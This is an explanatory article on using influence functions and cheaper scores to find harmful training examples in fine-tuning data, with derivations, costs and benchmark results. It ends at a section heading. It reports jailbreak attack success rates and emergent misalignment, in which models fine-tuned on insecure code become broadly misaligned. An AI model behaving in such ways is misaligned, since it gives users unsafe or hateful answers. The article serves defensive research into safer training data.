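# Influence functions for filtering fine-tuning data: how well they find harmful and low-quality examples

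## How influence functions score a training example

Influence functions are a statistical method for estimating how much each data point affects a fitted model. For a language model, the method gives every training example an influence score, which estimates how a chosen behaviour of the model would change if that example were given slightly more weight in training or removed.

Influence functions can be used to clean data for fine-tuning, the further training of an existing language model on a smaller, chosen dataset. Such a dataset may hold ten thousand example conversations, and a few of them may teach the model to help with fraud or give dangerous medical advice. A developer can use an influence function to look for these conversations with a calculation on the model already fine-tuned, then delete them and fine-tune again. The alternative is to leave out each conversation in turn, fine-tune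 without it and test the result. If one run takes an hour, ten thousand runs take more than a year, and they still don't identify conversations that do harm only in combination.

Influence functions come from robust statistics, the study of estimates that a few outliers cannot change much. Frank Hampel described the "influence curve" in 1974. Cook, Weisberg and other statisticians then used influence to check which data points most affected a regression, sometimes with as few as 24 points and ten parameters. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) applied the method to modern machine learning. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) scaled it to language models with up to 52 billion parameters. The previous record was a vision model with 300 million.

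### The derivation

The method needs three quantities. The loss L(z, θ) measures how badly a model with parameters θ does on an example z. For a language model, it is high when the model gives the example's text a low probability. The gradient ∇L lists the slope of that loss for each parameter, and training on the example moves the parameters down those slopes. The Hessian H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. It describes how the loss curves, and a large entry means that a small change in the parameters quickly worsens the fit to the training data.

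Training on N examples looks for the parameters θ\* that minimise the average loss:

θ\* = argmin (1/N) Σ L(zᵢ, θ)

Now give example k a little extra weight ε. The minimum shifts to a new place, which depends on ε:

θ(ε) = argmin [ (1/N) Σ L(zᵢ, θ) + ε L(zₖ, θ) ]

At a minimum the slope is zero in every direction. Writing J for the average loss, this means

∇J(θ(ε)) + ε ∇L(zₖ, θ(ε)) = 0

The equation holds for every small ε, so its derivative with respect to ε is zero as well. Taking that derivative at ε = 0 leaves

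H · dθ/dε + ∇L(zₖ, θ\*) = 0, and therefore dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(zₖ, θ\*)

That is the influence of example k on the parameters. Nobody inspects billions of parameters one by one, so the last step carries the result over to something of interest: the loss on a target, for instance an unsafe answer that the model has given. By the chain rule,

dL(target)/dε = −∇L(target)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(k)

Each example enters the average with weight 1/N, so removing example k is the same as setting ε to −1/N. The two minus signs cancel:

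**change in target loss when example k goes ≈ (1/N) ∇L(target)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(k)**

Whether to delete training examples with positive or negative scores depends on the target set, which contains examples of the behaviour that the developer wants to trace. If these are unsafe answers, the developer wants the loss on them to rise, because a higher loss means that the model is less likely to produce them. The developer should then delete the training examples with the largest positive scores and keep those with negative scores, which suppress the unsafe behaviour. If the target set contains safe answers, the candidates for deletion are the training examples with the most negative scores.

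Published formulas differ in sign. Koh and Liang reported the effect of adding weight to a training example, which keeps the minus sign in front. *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) follows this convention, so a training example that lowers the target loss gets a negative score. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) uses the removal form given here and points out that the sign flips. A developer who confuses the two conventions will delete examples from the wrong end of the ranking.

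The formula largely compares two gradients: the score tends to be positive if training on example k pushes the parameters in the same direction as training on the unsafe answer would. The inverse Hessian, H⁻¹, reweights that comparison. It shrinks the push in directions where moving the parameters would greatly increase the loss on the rest of the training data, and enlarges it in directions where the loss would barely change. Koh and Liang showed the effect with a simple classifier that tells handwritten 1s from 7s. Without H⁻¹, every 7 in the training set was scored as helpful for recognising a test image of a 7, and every 1 as harmful. With it, many of the training 7s were scored as harmful, because for the model they were very different from the test image. Leaving out the Hessian gives a score that takes less computation, called gradient similarity, which many studies use in place of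 the full formula.

### A worked case with four numbers

For example, a model that is a single number θ can be fit to the data 1, 2, 3 and 10 under the loss (θ − y)²/2. The best fit is the mean, θ\* = 4. The gradient for a data point y is θ − y, and the second derivative is 1 for every point, so H = 1.

Suppose that 10 stands for the unwanted behaviour and is also the target. Its gradient at θ = 4 is −6. The formula predicts that removing the 10 from the data moves the estimate by (1/4) × 1 × (−6) = −1.5, down to 2.5. The actual change is −2, because the mean of 1, 2 and 3 is 2. The predicted rise in the loss at the target is (1/4) × (−6) × (−6) = 9, but the actual rise is 14, from 18 to 32.

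| Removed point | Shift of θ, predicted | Shift of θ, actual | Change in loss at 10, predicted | Change in loss at 10, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.75 | +1.00 | −4.5 | −5.5 |
| 2 | +0.50 | +0.67 | −3.0 | −3.8 |
| 3 | +0.25 | +0.33 | −1.5 | −1.9 |
| 10 | −1.50 | −2.00 | +9.0 | +14.0 |

The shortfall of 5 has two causes. First, the formula uses the curvature of all four points, although one has been removed. The remaining three have only three quarters of that curvature, so the actual change in θ is −1.5 ÷ 3/4 = −2. Correcting for this alone increases the predicted rise from 9 to 12. The other 2 units of the shortfall arise because the formula uses the target loss's slope at θ = 4 for the whole move, but the loss gets steeper as θ falls to 2.

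The first correction, called the Newton step, uses the Hessian of the remaining data. *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) analyses both methods for convex models and explains why the Newton step is markedly more accurate in some settings. *Rescaled Influence Functions* (2025) adds up the Newton steps for single examples to predict the effect of removing a whole group.

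In a dataset of realistic size, the prediction error for a single example is very small. In the fitted-mean case, the actual shift is N/(N − 1) times the predicted one, a factor of 1.33 for four points and 1.0001 for ten thousand. But a filter removes many examples at once, and removing a fifth of the data moves a mean by 1.25 times the sum of the individual predictions, however large the dataset. The predicted ranking is more reliable than the predicted sizes. Every prediction in the table is too small, but the four points are in the right order, and a filter uses only the order.

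### What the formula assumes, and how damping patches it

The derivation assumes three conditions. First, the model has converged, so the gradient of the training loss is zero. Second, the loss is smooth and strictly convex, like a bowl with one lowest point, so H has an inverse and there is exactly one new minimum. Third, the change in the example's weight is small enough for a straight-line estimate. The four-number case fully meets the first two conditions, and all of its error comes from the third.

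Neural networks routinely violate the first two assumptions. Developers stop training early to save computing time or avoid overfitting, and a network with more parameters than data has many equally good minima. Each eigenvalue of the Hessian H gives the curvature of the loss along one direction. It is positive where the loss curves upward, zero where the loss is flat and the parameters can change without affecting the fit, and negative where the loss curves downward. Inverting H means dividing by these eigenvalues, so a zero makes the inverse impossible, a value near zero inflates that direction's contribution to the score, and a negative value reverses the contribution's sign.

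The standard fix is damping, which adds a small constant λ to every eigenvalue by replacing H with H + λI. With λ = 0.01, eigenvalues of 2, 0 and −0.005 become 2.01, 0.01 and 0.005, so the inverse exists. Recent work usually also replaces H with the Gauss-Newton matrix, an approximation that never has negative eigenvalues. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) explains that any positive λ is then enough to make the matrix invertible.

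Koh and Liang tested damping on a small image classifier that had not converged after 500,000 steps. For the 100 most influential training images, the predicted and actual changes in loss had a correlation of 0.86. This is encouraging, but the network had only 2,616 parameters, and they measured the actual change by removing the image and continuing training from the existing parameters instead of retraining from scratch.

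The difference turns out to be important. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, split the gap between influence estimates and real retraining into five parts and measured each. Three of them dominated:

- Retraining from scratch can end in a different minimum, while the formula describes a nudge from the present one.
- Damping amounts to a penalty on leaving the old parameters. (In the four-number case, λ = 1 would halve the predicted shift to −0.75.)
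- Where training stopped early, a retrained model also changes simply because it trains for longer.

The two parts that look most like errors, the straight-line approximation and the inexact inverse, were at least ten times smaller than the others in most networks. Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions instead give a good estimate of how the model would change if the example were removed while the model's other predictions stayed close to their current values. They think this estimate works just as well for spotting mislabelled data.

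It is less reassuring for anyone who filters data, because they do retrain, starting from the model as it was before fine-tuning. The mismatch may be milder here than for a network trained from random parameters, since every fine-tuning run begins from the same pre-trained model. A second justification for the method doesn't require convexity. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) start from unrolled differentiation, which traces an example's effect through every update of a training run and needs more computation than influence functions. They prove that influence functions approximate it when training goes on for long enough. So the broken assumptions don't necessarily mean the method will fail, though Li and colleagues count them among the reasons for its failures on language models. Experiments are needed to determine whether it works on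 a given dataset.

### From scores to a filter

Filtering with influence scores involves choosing a target set, scoring every training example against it, ranking the examples, removing the highest-ranked ones, and fine-tuning the original model again on the rest.

The target set determines what the filter looks for. When there are several target answers, a training example's score is usually the mean over all of them, as in *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning* (2025). The formula is linear in the target's gradient, so a developer can average the gradients first and score the dataset once. An unsafe answer's gradient also reflects its language, tone and format, so if the answer is a numbered list, training examples can score highly because they are numbered lists too.

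Scoring a contrast between two outputs can improve the ranking of training examples. In their work on grammar, Sindlinger and colleagues scored sentences such as "The boy hurt himself" and subtracted the score for "The boy hurt herself", which cancels out whatever the two have in common. For two of the four grammatical patterns they tested, the ranking was inadequate without this subtraction. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) use a similar contrast for safety in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*. They sample ten answers to each test question, have a language model grade how misaligned each answer is, and give the better and worse answers opposite signs in the target gradient.

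Choosing where to cut the ranking is also difficult, because the scores have no natural cutoff. *Analyzing the Use of Influence Functions for Instance-Specific Data Filtering* (2022) describes an attempt to cut translation data at the largest drop in the ranked scores. This would have removed fewer than five examples, far fewer than the researchers had planted, and the scores levelled off after that drop. In practice, people choose a round percentage in advance, such as the top 10% or 20%. If bad examples make up 1% of the data, most of what they delete is harmless.

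Only the scoring step is peculiar to influence functions. Other scores can fill the same place, and most of them are cheaper:

- A moderation classifier is a model trained to label text as harmful or harmless. WildGuard, which Paulo and colleagues use, judges both user requests and model responses, and its probability of "unsafe" can serve as a score.
- An LLM judge is a general language model that reads each training example and grades it against a written rubric. Rosser and Lee, in *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, had Gemini 3 Flash give each document a mark from −5 to 5.
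- A probe is a direction in the model's internal activations that marks a trait such as refusal. Rosser and Lee find it by fitting a simple classifier to the activations of texts that show the trait and texts that do not, and score a training example by how far its own activations lie along that direction.
- Representation similarity compares the model's activations on a training example with its activations on the target, and needs no gradients.

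All of these measure what an example contains or resembles, which may or may not be a good proxy for how training on it would change the model.

### Measuring whether the filter worked

Researchers who plant the bad examples themselves can check how many the filter finds. If a filter ranks ten training examples and places the three harmful ones first, third and sixth, deleting the top four removes two harmful and two harmless examples. Precision is the share of deleted examples that are harmful, 2 of 4, or 50%. Recall is the share of harmful examples that are deleted, 2 of 3, or 67%.

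AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, evaluates the whole ranking without choosing a cutoff. A common way to compute it is to average the precision at each harmful example's rank. If the three harmful examples in a list rank 1st, 3rd and 6th, the score is (1/1 + 2/3 + 3/6)/3 = 0.72. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random ordering of a long list scores roughly the share of harmful examples in it.

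Some studies report a different measure, the area under the ROC curve (AUC). It equals the chance that a random harmful example ranks above a random harmless one. In this example, that holds for 17 of the 21 possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.81. When harmful examples are rare, the AUC can make a filter look much better than it is. Suppose a dataset of 10,000 examples contains 20 harmful ones, and a filter ranks 100 harmless examples above all 20. The AUC is 0.99, but catching all 20 means deleting 120 examples at a precision of 17%, and the AUPRC is only about 0.09.

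Attack success rate measures the model, not the ranking. It is the share of harmful requests or jailbreak attempts (prompts built to get round a model's safeguards) that the model answers unsafely. A model that answers 60 of 200 unsafely has a rate of 30%.

The first kind of measurement needs no retraining, but it can't replace the second, because a label describes what an example looks like and the developer cares about what the example does to the model. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, observed in their own labelled data that some bad examples produce a much worse model than others. Harmless-looking examples can also make a model worse. Sindlinger and colleagues trained small language models with and without the sentences that show a given grammatical pattern, and then looked at which training sentences got the ten highest influence scores. Up to 86% of these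 sentences showed the pattern in one case. For reflexive pronouns like "himself", the figure was at most 30%, while a plain keyword search reached 100%. But many of the sentences that a count of labels treats as errors were relevant in a looser way. For example, "the boy hurt his knee" plausibly helps a model to learn "the boy hurt himself".

Paulo and colleagues found the same with safety data. They mixed good and bad advice in equal parts and used both WildGuard and an influence function to identify the bad advice. The influence function used EK-FAC, an approximation that makes the inverse Hessian computable for language models. WildGuard was almost flawless, with an AUC of 0.9998, compared with 0.9171 for the influence function. But when they removed the top-ranked examples and retrained the model, filtering by influence scores changed its behaviour at least as much as filtering with WildGuard.

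The retraining test therefore has to provide enough evidence by itself. It involves removing the selected examples, fine-tuning again, and measuring the new model. The test needs a baseline because shrinking the dataset can change the model regardless of which examples are removed. Suppose filtering lowers the attack success rate from 30% to 12%. If deleting the same number of examples at random lowers it to 27%, the choice of examples accounts for 15 of the 18 points. If random deletion lowers it to 13%, the choice accounts for only 1 point.

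Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 ordinary chats. A model fine-tuned on this mix gave misaligned answers to 18.72% of unrelated questions. Each filter then removed 6,000 examples. Random removal lowered the rate by a quarter, to 13.94%. EK-FAC found 71% of the bad examples and lowered it to 12.15%, but with 800 graded answers per model, its advantage of under two points over random removal is within the noise. A method that compares activations found slightly fewer of the bad examples, 68%, but lowered the rate to 6.14%, so choosing between the two methods by recall alone would have meant choosing the less effective one.

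The effect of deleting random examples is hard to guess beforehand. In Paulo and colleagues' experiments with bad career advice, where every training example was bad, deleting a random 20% barely changed the misalignment rate of about 45%. One retrained model is also not enough to measure a filter's effect. Mlodozeniec and colleagues stress that two runs on identical data give different models, because the starting values and the order of the examples are partly random. Paulo and colleagues trained twelve models for each filter they tested, using four random initialisations and three orderings of the data.

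The same test should measure capability, because a developer could get a safe result by deleting the whole dataset and keeping the original model, which would lack whatever the fine-tuning was meant to add.

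## What it costs to score a large dataset

For a modern language model, the Hessian and the full set of training gradients in the influence formula are both too big to handle directly. A model with 7 billion parameters has a Hessian with 7 billion squared entries, or about 4.9 × 10¹⁹, which would fill 98 million terabytes at two bytes per entry. Inverting it by standard methods takes roughly the cube of the parameter count, or 3.4 × 10²⁹ operations. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations per second would need about eleven million years.

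Influence functions use a gradient for every example. For a model with 7 billion parameters, each gradient has 7 billion entries and takes up 14 gigabytes at 16 bits per entry. Tulu 3, a widely used open dataset for fine-tuning, has 939,343 examples, so their gradients would fill about 13 petabytes. A developer can avoid storing them by discarding each gradient after using it, but then every new target set requires another pass over the whole dataset, which takes about as much compute as one training pass.

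The formula uses H⁻¹ only in the product H⁻¹∇L(target), a single vector with as many entries as a gradient. A developer can compute this vector once per target set and then take its dot product with each training gradient, which reduces computation without losing accuracy. Practical methods differ in how they approximate the vector and how they shrink the training gradients.

### Approximating the inverse Hessian

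LiSSA finds the vector by repeated correction. Write v for the target's gradient, start with s = v, and repeat the update

s ← v + s − Hs

When s stops changing, Hs = v, so s is H⁻¹v. Computing Hs takes about as much compute as a few gradients and doesn't require writing out H itself. In one dimension, with H = 0.5 and v = 1, s takes the values 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and approaches 2, which is 1 ÷ 0.5. Convergence is slow in flat directions, where H is small. With H = 0.01, s needs about 460 rounds to come within 1% of the answer. LiSSA also estimates each Hs from a small random batch of training data, which adds noise, and it has to start again for each new target. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* reduces the number of rounds by using EK-FAC to guide the updates.

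DataInf replaces the iteration with a closed formula. It approximates the Hessian as an average over training examples, in which each example contributes the matrix ggᵀ formed from its gradient g, plus damping. The inverse of such an average is hard to compute, but the inverse for a single example needs only one dot product:

(ggᵀ + λI)⁻¹ = (1/λ) (I − ggᵀ / (λ + gᵀg))

DataInf therefore inverts each example's matrix separately and averages the inverses, which gives a different answer from inverting the average. For example, if two examples have curvatures of 1 and 3, the inverse of their average is 0.5, but the average of their inverses is 0.67. The error can grow with the number of parameters in a layer, so DataInf suits LoRA fine-tuning, which keeps the original parameters fixed and trains two thin matrices added to each layer. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, LoRA of rank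 8 trains 65,536 parameters instead of 16.8 million.

EK-FAC relies on two assumptions about the Hessian's structure. The first is that parameters in different layers don't interact, so the Hessian splits into one block per layer. The block for a 4,096 by 4,096 layer is still too large, with 2.8 × 10¹⁴ entries. At each token, a layer's gradient is the product of two vectors, the layer's inputs and the gradient at its outputs. The second assumption is that these two vectors are statistically independent. The block then factors into one matrix for the inputs and one for the output gradients, with 34 million entries between them, and inverting these two matrices gives the inverse of the whole block. Assuming independence tends to give the wrong size for the curvature, so a final step measures it again along the directions that the two matrices define.

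EK-FAC makes the curvature manageable but leaves the training gradients at full size, so a developer has to recompute them for each new batch of targets. To recompute them less often, Grosse and colleagues compressed the target gradients so that more of them fit in memory and share one pass over the training data. Kowal and colleagues estimated the two matrices from only 5,000 examples and used only the model's attention layers. When they used only every fifth or sixth layer, the correlation with the full scores stayed above 0.9 in most settings but fell to between 0.6 and 0.7 for bad medical advice and wrong maths solutions.

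### Leaving the Hessian out

Gradient similarity treats the Hessian as the identity matrix, which leaves the dot product of the training example's gradient and the target's gradient. In TracIn, this dot product is derived from the training run. A training step on an example moves the model's parameters against that example's gradient, and the target's loss falls by approximately the learning rate times the dot product. TracIn adds up these amounts over several saved checkpoints. Filtering studies often compute gradient similarity at just one checkpoint.

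Without the Hessian, directions that many training examples share, such as a push towards the format of a chat reply, keep their full weight. The dot product also favours examples with large gradients. Against a target gradient of (1, 0), a training gradient of (10, 10) scores 10, while one of (1, 0) scores only 1 even though it points in the same direction as the target. Cosine similarity divides by the gradients' lengths and gives 0.71 and 1 respectively.

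This correction helps in practice. *DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for attribution methods, hid fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 harmless chats. With gradients from Llama 3.2 1B, a small open model, the cosine version reached an average AUPRC of 0.686, compared with 0.550 for the dot product.

### Compressing the gradients

Dropping the Hessian still leaves the 13 petabytes, which most methods reduce by random projection. They multiply each gradient by a fixed matrix of random numbers to get a much shorter vector. The dot product of two projected vectors equals the original dot product on average, and the error shrinks as the projected vectors get longer. TRAK projects the gradients this way and then computes the curvature in the smaller space. With 8,192 dimensions, the curvature matrix has 67 million entries, which is small enough for a computer to invert.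 TRAK also averages its scores over several trained models.

LESS adapts the idea to choosing fine-tuning data. In *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Xiao and Aranguri (2026) used LESS on preference pairs, each with a preferred and a rejected answer to the same prompt. They trained a LoRA on a random 5% of the data for four epochs. At several checkpoints, they computed each pair's gradient for the LoRA parameters only, rescaled it as the Adam optimiser would, and projected it to 8,192 numbers. They then compared the result with the target gradients and averaged the scores over the checkpoints. At two bytes per number, vectors of this length for all of Tulu 3 would take 15 gigabytes per checkpoint. The trade-off is that LESS omits the Hessian and covers only the parameter changes that the LoRA can make.

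A projection matrix can itself be too large. Reducing the gradient of one 4,096 by 4,096 layer to 1,024 numbers takes a matrix of 17 billion random numbers. LoGra avoids this by projecting the layer's inputs and output gradients separately, each from 4,096 numbers to 32, before multiplying them. The result is a 32 by 32 matrix, which also has 1,024 numbers, but the two random matrices contain only 262,144 numbers in total, and the full gradient never has to be held in memory.

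*LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) compresses each projected matrix further by replacing it with its best rank-1 approximation, a column times a row. A 32 by 32 matrix then takes 64 numbers to store instead of 1,024. To compare two examples, LoRIF multiplies the dot product of their columns by the dot product of their rows in each layer, then adds up the results over the layers. It keeps the Hessian correction but computes it only in the directions where the training gradients vary most.

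Rank-1 storage is a crude approximation. It captures only 31 to 39% of the squared size of the projected gradients in OLMo 3 7B, an open model, and 55 to 74% in the larger Apertus 70B. But it frees storage for a finer projection, and Li, Le and colleagues found that a finer projection stored this way gives better scores than a coarser one stored exactly.

### The SimpleLoRIF recipe

Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, simplified LoRIF enough to score all of Tulu 3 in about an hour. Their method, SimpleLoRIF, works as follows:

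1. Run each training example through Qwen 3 0.6B, a model with 0.6 billion parameters.
2. Backpropagate through the last four transformer blocks only. (Backpropagation computes gradients from the output end of the network, so it can stop there.)
3. Project each layer's gradient to a 32 by 32 matrix and store its rank-1 version.
4. Do the same for the target set, 43,469 unsafe answers, and group these into clusters.
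5. Score each training example by its gradient similarity to the nearest cluster, with no Hessian.
6. Remove the 20% of training examples with the highest scores and fine-tune larger models on the rest.

Qwen 3 has seven such layers in each block, so each example is stored as 1,792 numbers, and all of Tulu 3 fits in about 3.4 gigabytes. Stopping after four blocks also avoids most of the backward pass, which normally takes about twice as much compute as the forward pass.

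Reddy and colleagues used a test on maths problems to choose four blocks. They checked whether a test problem that a model had newly learned to solve lay close, in gradient space, to some training problem. Two blocks gave an AUC of 0.65, four gave 0.684, and six or eight added little. Even 0.684 is modest, and a test on maths may not show which layers matter for safety. Shrinking the scoring model reduced accuracy too much on this test, although the model they used for Tulu 3 is itself very small.

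They left out the Hessian because a filter needs only a ranking, so the size of the scores doesn't matter. This reason is not fully convincing, because the inverse Hessian also changes the order of the examples, as Koh and Liang showed with handwritten digits. The paper's tests of less demanding settings covered the projection size, the number of blocks, the text length and the size of the scoring model, but not the Hessian. Models fine-tuned on the filtered data did resist jailbreaks better, so the simplified scores carry some useful information, but it is still unknown whether the full LoRIF scores would have done better.

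### Reported costs

The H100 and H200 in the table are Nvidia data-centre chips, and the A6000 is an older, slower workstation card.

| Method | Data scored | Scoring model | Hardware | Time or cost | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleLoRIF | 939,343 instruction examples | Qwen 3 0.6B | 8 H100s | 61 minutes | Reddy and colleagues |
| LoRIF, building the stored index | 2.2 million instruction examples | OLMo 3 7B | 1 H200 | 68 to 72 hours | Li, Le and colleagues |
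| EK-FAC | 25,000 documents | OLMo 3 7B | 8 H200s | about 2 hours | Rosser and Lee |
| LESS | 378,341 preference pairs | OLMo 2 7B | H100 | 128 GPU-hours ($320) | Xiao and Aranguri |
| Probe | the same pairs | OLMo 2 7B | H100 | 12 GPU-hours ($30) | Xiao and Aranguri |
| LLM judge | the same pairs | a general language model | – | $500 | Xiao and Aranguri |
| Influence functions (EK-FAC) | 1,000 examples | 7B or 8B model | not given | 1,161 seconds | Kowal and colleagues |
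| Activation filter | the same examples | 7B or 8B model | not given | 57 seconds | Kowal and colleagues |
| EK-FAC | about 10,000 chats | Llama 3.2 1B | A6000 | 12 GPU-hours | Jiao and colleagues |
| DataInf | the same chats | Llama 3.2 1B | A6000 | 10 GPU-hours | Jiao and colleagues |
| LESS | the same chats | Llama 3.2 1B | A6000 | 2.5 GPU-hours | Jiao and colleagues |
| Gradient similarity | the same chats | Llama 3.2 1B | A6000 | 1.25 GPU-hours | Jiao and colleagues |

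Only rows from the same study are directly comparable. Per GPU-hour, SimpleLoRIF scored about 115,000 examples, LESS 3,000 preference pairs, and the EK-FAC run on OLMo 1,600 documents. A large part of SimpleLoRIF's advantage comes from its smaller scoring model, Qwen 3 0.6B, which has about one-twelfth as many parameters as a 7B model. The texts also differ in length. A preference pair contains two answers, Rosser and Lee kept documents of up to 8,192 tokens, and Li, Le and colleagues cut theirs off at 1,024 tokens.

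The figures also leave out different parts of the work. The 1,161 seconds exclude computing the inverse Hessian, so the real gap to the activation filter is wider than a factor of 20. The $30 for the probe covers only the ranking. To build the probe, Xiao and Aranguri first generated 100 answers to each of 8,000 prompts, with and without an added instruction, from each of two versions of the model. A language model then graded all 3.2 million answers. LESS used the same 150 prompts from this search as the probe did, so the comparison between the two is still fair, but a developer starting from nothing will pay far more than $30.

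How often the developer wants to score the dataset against new criteria also matters, because stored gradients can be reused. Once the LoRIF index for OLMo existed, scoring all 2.2 million examples against 1,000 new targets took between 36 seconds and 8 minutes, depending on the settings. An LLM judge usually has to read the whole dataset again for each new rubric.

Jiao and colleagues needed about 4 A6000 hours to fine-tune Llama 3.2 1B on their chats, and scoring the data with EK-FAC took three times as much GPU time. They lacked the memory and computing time to run EK-FAC or DataInf on an 8B model. This reflects their setup more than a limit of EK-FAC, since Rosser and Lee ran it on a 7B model and Grosse and colleagues ran it on a much larger one.

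### Checking scores against real retraining

The standard measure of an attribution method's accuracy is the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which tests how well the method's scores predict the performance of models trained on only part of the data. Researchers draw many random subsets of the training set and train a model on each. For every subset, they add up the scores of its examples to predict how well that model will do on a target. The LDS is the rank correlation between the predicted and actual results, and it is about 0 for random scores. If the predictions for four subsets are 4, 3, 0 and −1, and the models' actual order differs only in that the middle two are swapped, the LDS is 0.8.

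Li, Le and colleagues calculated the LDS on GPT-2 small, a model with 124 million parameters. They drew 100 random halves of a training set of 232,585 text passages and trained five models on each half, 500 in total.

| Method | LDS | Stored training gradients | Time to score 487 targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | 0.394 | none | 20 hours |
| LoRIF, rank 32 | 0.343 | 511 GiB | 287 seconds |
| LoGra, fine projection | 0.312 | 575 GiB | 211 seconds |
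| LoGra, coarser projection | 0.214 | 144 GiB | 56 seconds |
| LoRIF, rank 1 | 0.207 | 17 GiB | 26 seconds |
| Gradient dot product | 0.058 | 575 GiB | 210 seconds |
| Representation similarity | 0.010 | none (0.3 GiB of activations) | 0.15 seconds |

Even the best method's LDS is far below a perfect 1. The Hessian correction makes a large difference here. LoGra with the fine projection scored 0.312, while the gradient dot product, which uses a projection of the same size but no correction, scored 0.058. Rank-1 storage also lowers the LDS. With the same projection and uncompressed gradients, LoRIF scored 0.353, but it needed 2,298 GiB.

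Retraining hundreds of times is impractical for larger models, so Li, Le and colleagues instead trained the finished model for one more step on the training examples that a method ranked highest for a target text. They then measured how much the probability of that text rose. On OLMo 3 7B, the rise was 0.99% for LoRIF, 0.55% for LoGra, 0.41% for the gradient dot product and 0.14% for representation similarity. The Hessian seems to matter less by this measure, but the gradient dot product predicts the effect of a single training step, so the test probably favors that method.

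A developer who wants to filter data needs to know whether a higher LDS leads to a better filter. The most direct evidence is a removal test that Li, Le and colleagues ran on GPT-2 small with ten target texts. They deleted the 25% of training passages with the highest scores, retrained the model, and measured its perplexity on the target texts (higher perplexity means worse prediction). Perplexity rose by 13.1 with LoRIF's scores and by 12.7 with LoGra's. LoRIF, which has the higher LDS, therefore found slightly more influential data, but its advantage was about 3%, and it was within the noise when fewer passages were deleted.

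For safety, the available results don't show that a more faithful method makes a better filter. Representation similarity has almost no fidelity as measured by LDS. Yet in DATE-LM, when Jiao and colleagues scored the data with Llama 3.2 1B, it found unsafe examples better than any of the gradient methods. Its AUPRC was 0.759, compared with 0.695 for LESS, 0.609 for EK-FAC and 0.552 for DataInf. WildGuard, the moderation classifier, reached 0.827. When the researchers added safe refusals of harmful requests to the data, EK-FAC fell to 0.334 and representation similarity to 0.597, because both misidentified many of the refusals as unsafe answers. WildGuard fell only to 0.817.

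For each of four methods, Jiao and colleagues also removed the 30 highest-ranked examples and retrained. Across three models and three sets of unsafe data, LESS gave the lowest attack success rate in all nine cases, even though WildGuard was better at detection. This favours gradients, but they report no random-removal baseline and did not retrain after filtering with EK-FAC. Some of the results also look noisy. In one case, an 8B model had an attack success rate of 74% after removal of the examples that representation similarity had flagged, compared with 60% with no filtering.

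The scores that take less compute did better in other retraining tests, just as comparing activations beat EK-FAC in Rosser and Lee's. Jiao and colleagues also used scores to select useful data, choosing 10,000 of 200,000 examples to train Llama 3.1 8B for each of three capability benchmarks. Gradient similarity did slightly worse than the average random selection on all three. A weighted form of representation similarity beat that average on two and tied it on the third.

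One reason for the mismatch may be that the LDS concerns the loss on one specific text when a random half of the data is missing, while a safety filter removes a selected slice of the data to change how the model responds to many different prompts. The choice of target text can also matter more than the choice of algorithm. When Jiao and colleagues replaced the reference answers in their target set with the model's own unsafe answers, the AUPRC of LESS on one of the datasets fell from 0.724 to 0.006.

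### Using one model's scores to filter another model's data

Scoring data with a small model and training a large one on the filtered data saves a lot of computing, but it works only if the same examples harm both models. This seems to be the case for general resistance to jailbreaks. Reddy and colleagues scored Tulu 3 once, with Qwen 3 0.6B, and fine-tuned four other models on the filtered data. Attack success rates fell in all four (Qwen 3 1.7B, Llama 3.2 1B, OLMo 2 1B and Llama 3.1 8B).

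Their results are much less encouraging for emergent misalignment, the broad bad behaviour that can appear after fine-tuning on narrow bad examples, in this case code with security holes. They collected harmful answers from two models already fine-tuned on insecure code, one based on Mistral Small 24B and one on Qwen2.5-Coder 32B. Then they tested whether gradient similarity to these answers ranked 6,000 insecure code examples above 6,000 matching secure ones.

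| Model that computes the gradients | AUC with its own harmful answers | AUC with the other model's harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, after fine-tuning on insecure code | 0.865 | 0.832 |
| Qwen, after fine-tuning on insecure code | 0.604 | 0.247 |
| Mistral, before that fine-tuning | 0.431 | 0.502 |
| Qwen, before that fine-tuning | 0.552 | 0.535 |

An AUC of 0.247 is much worse than chance, and a filter based on these scores would have removed mostly secure code. Qwen's gradients worked poorly even with its own answers, while Mistral's worked with either set of answers.

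The two experiments test different kinds of transfer. In the Tulu 3 experiment, one model computed all the gradients and other models trained on the selected data. The insecure code experiment used harmful answers from a different model than the one that computed the gradients, and it involved no retraining. Reddy and colleagues suggest that the link between insecure code and harms such as hateful answers is indirect and specific to each model, while the signal in Tulu 3 is more general. That is plausible, but they tried only one scoring model on Tulu 3, so it is unclear how much the result depends on that choice.

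Using a larger scoring model does not reliably improve results. Among versions of Qwen2.5-Coder not trained on insecure code, the AUC rose from 0.507 at 0.5 billion parameters to 0.590 at 14 billion, then fell to 0.552 at 32 billion. In DATE-LM, when Jiao and colleagues moved from Llama 3.2 1B to Llama 3.1 8B, the average AUPRC fell from 0.695 to 0.627 for LESS but rose from 0.759 to 0.989 for representation similarity.

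The scoring model's prior training can matter more than its size. Mistral's gradients did not separate insecure code from secure code well until the model had been fine-tuned on the insecure code. To find the examples that cause misalignment in data like this, a developer may first have to train a misaligned model.

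## Twenty harmful answers among ordinary instructions

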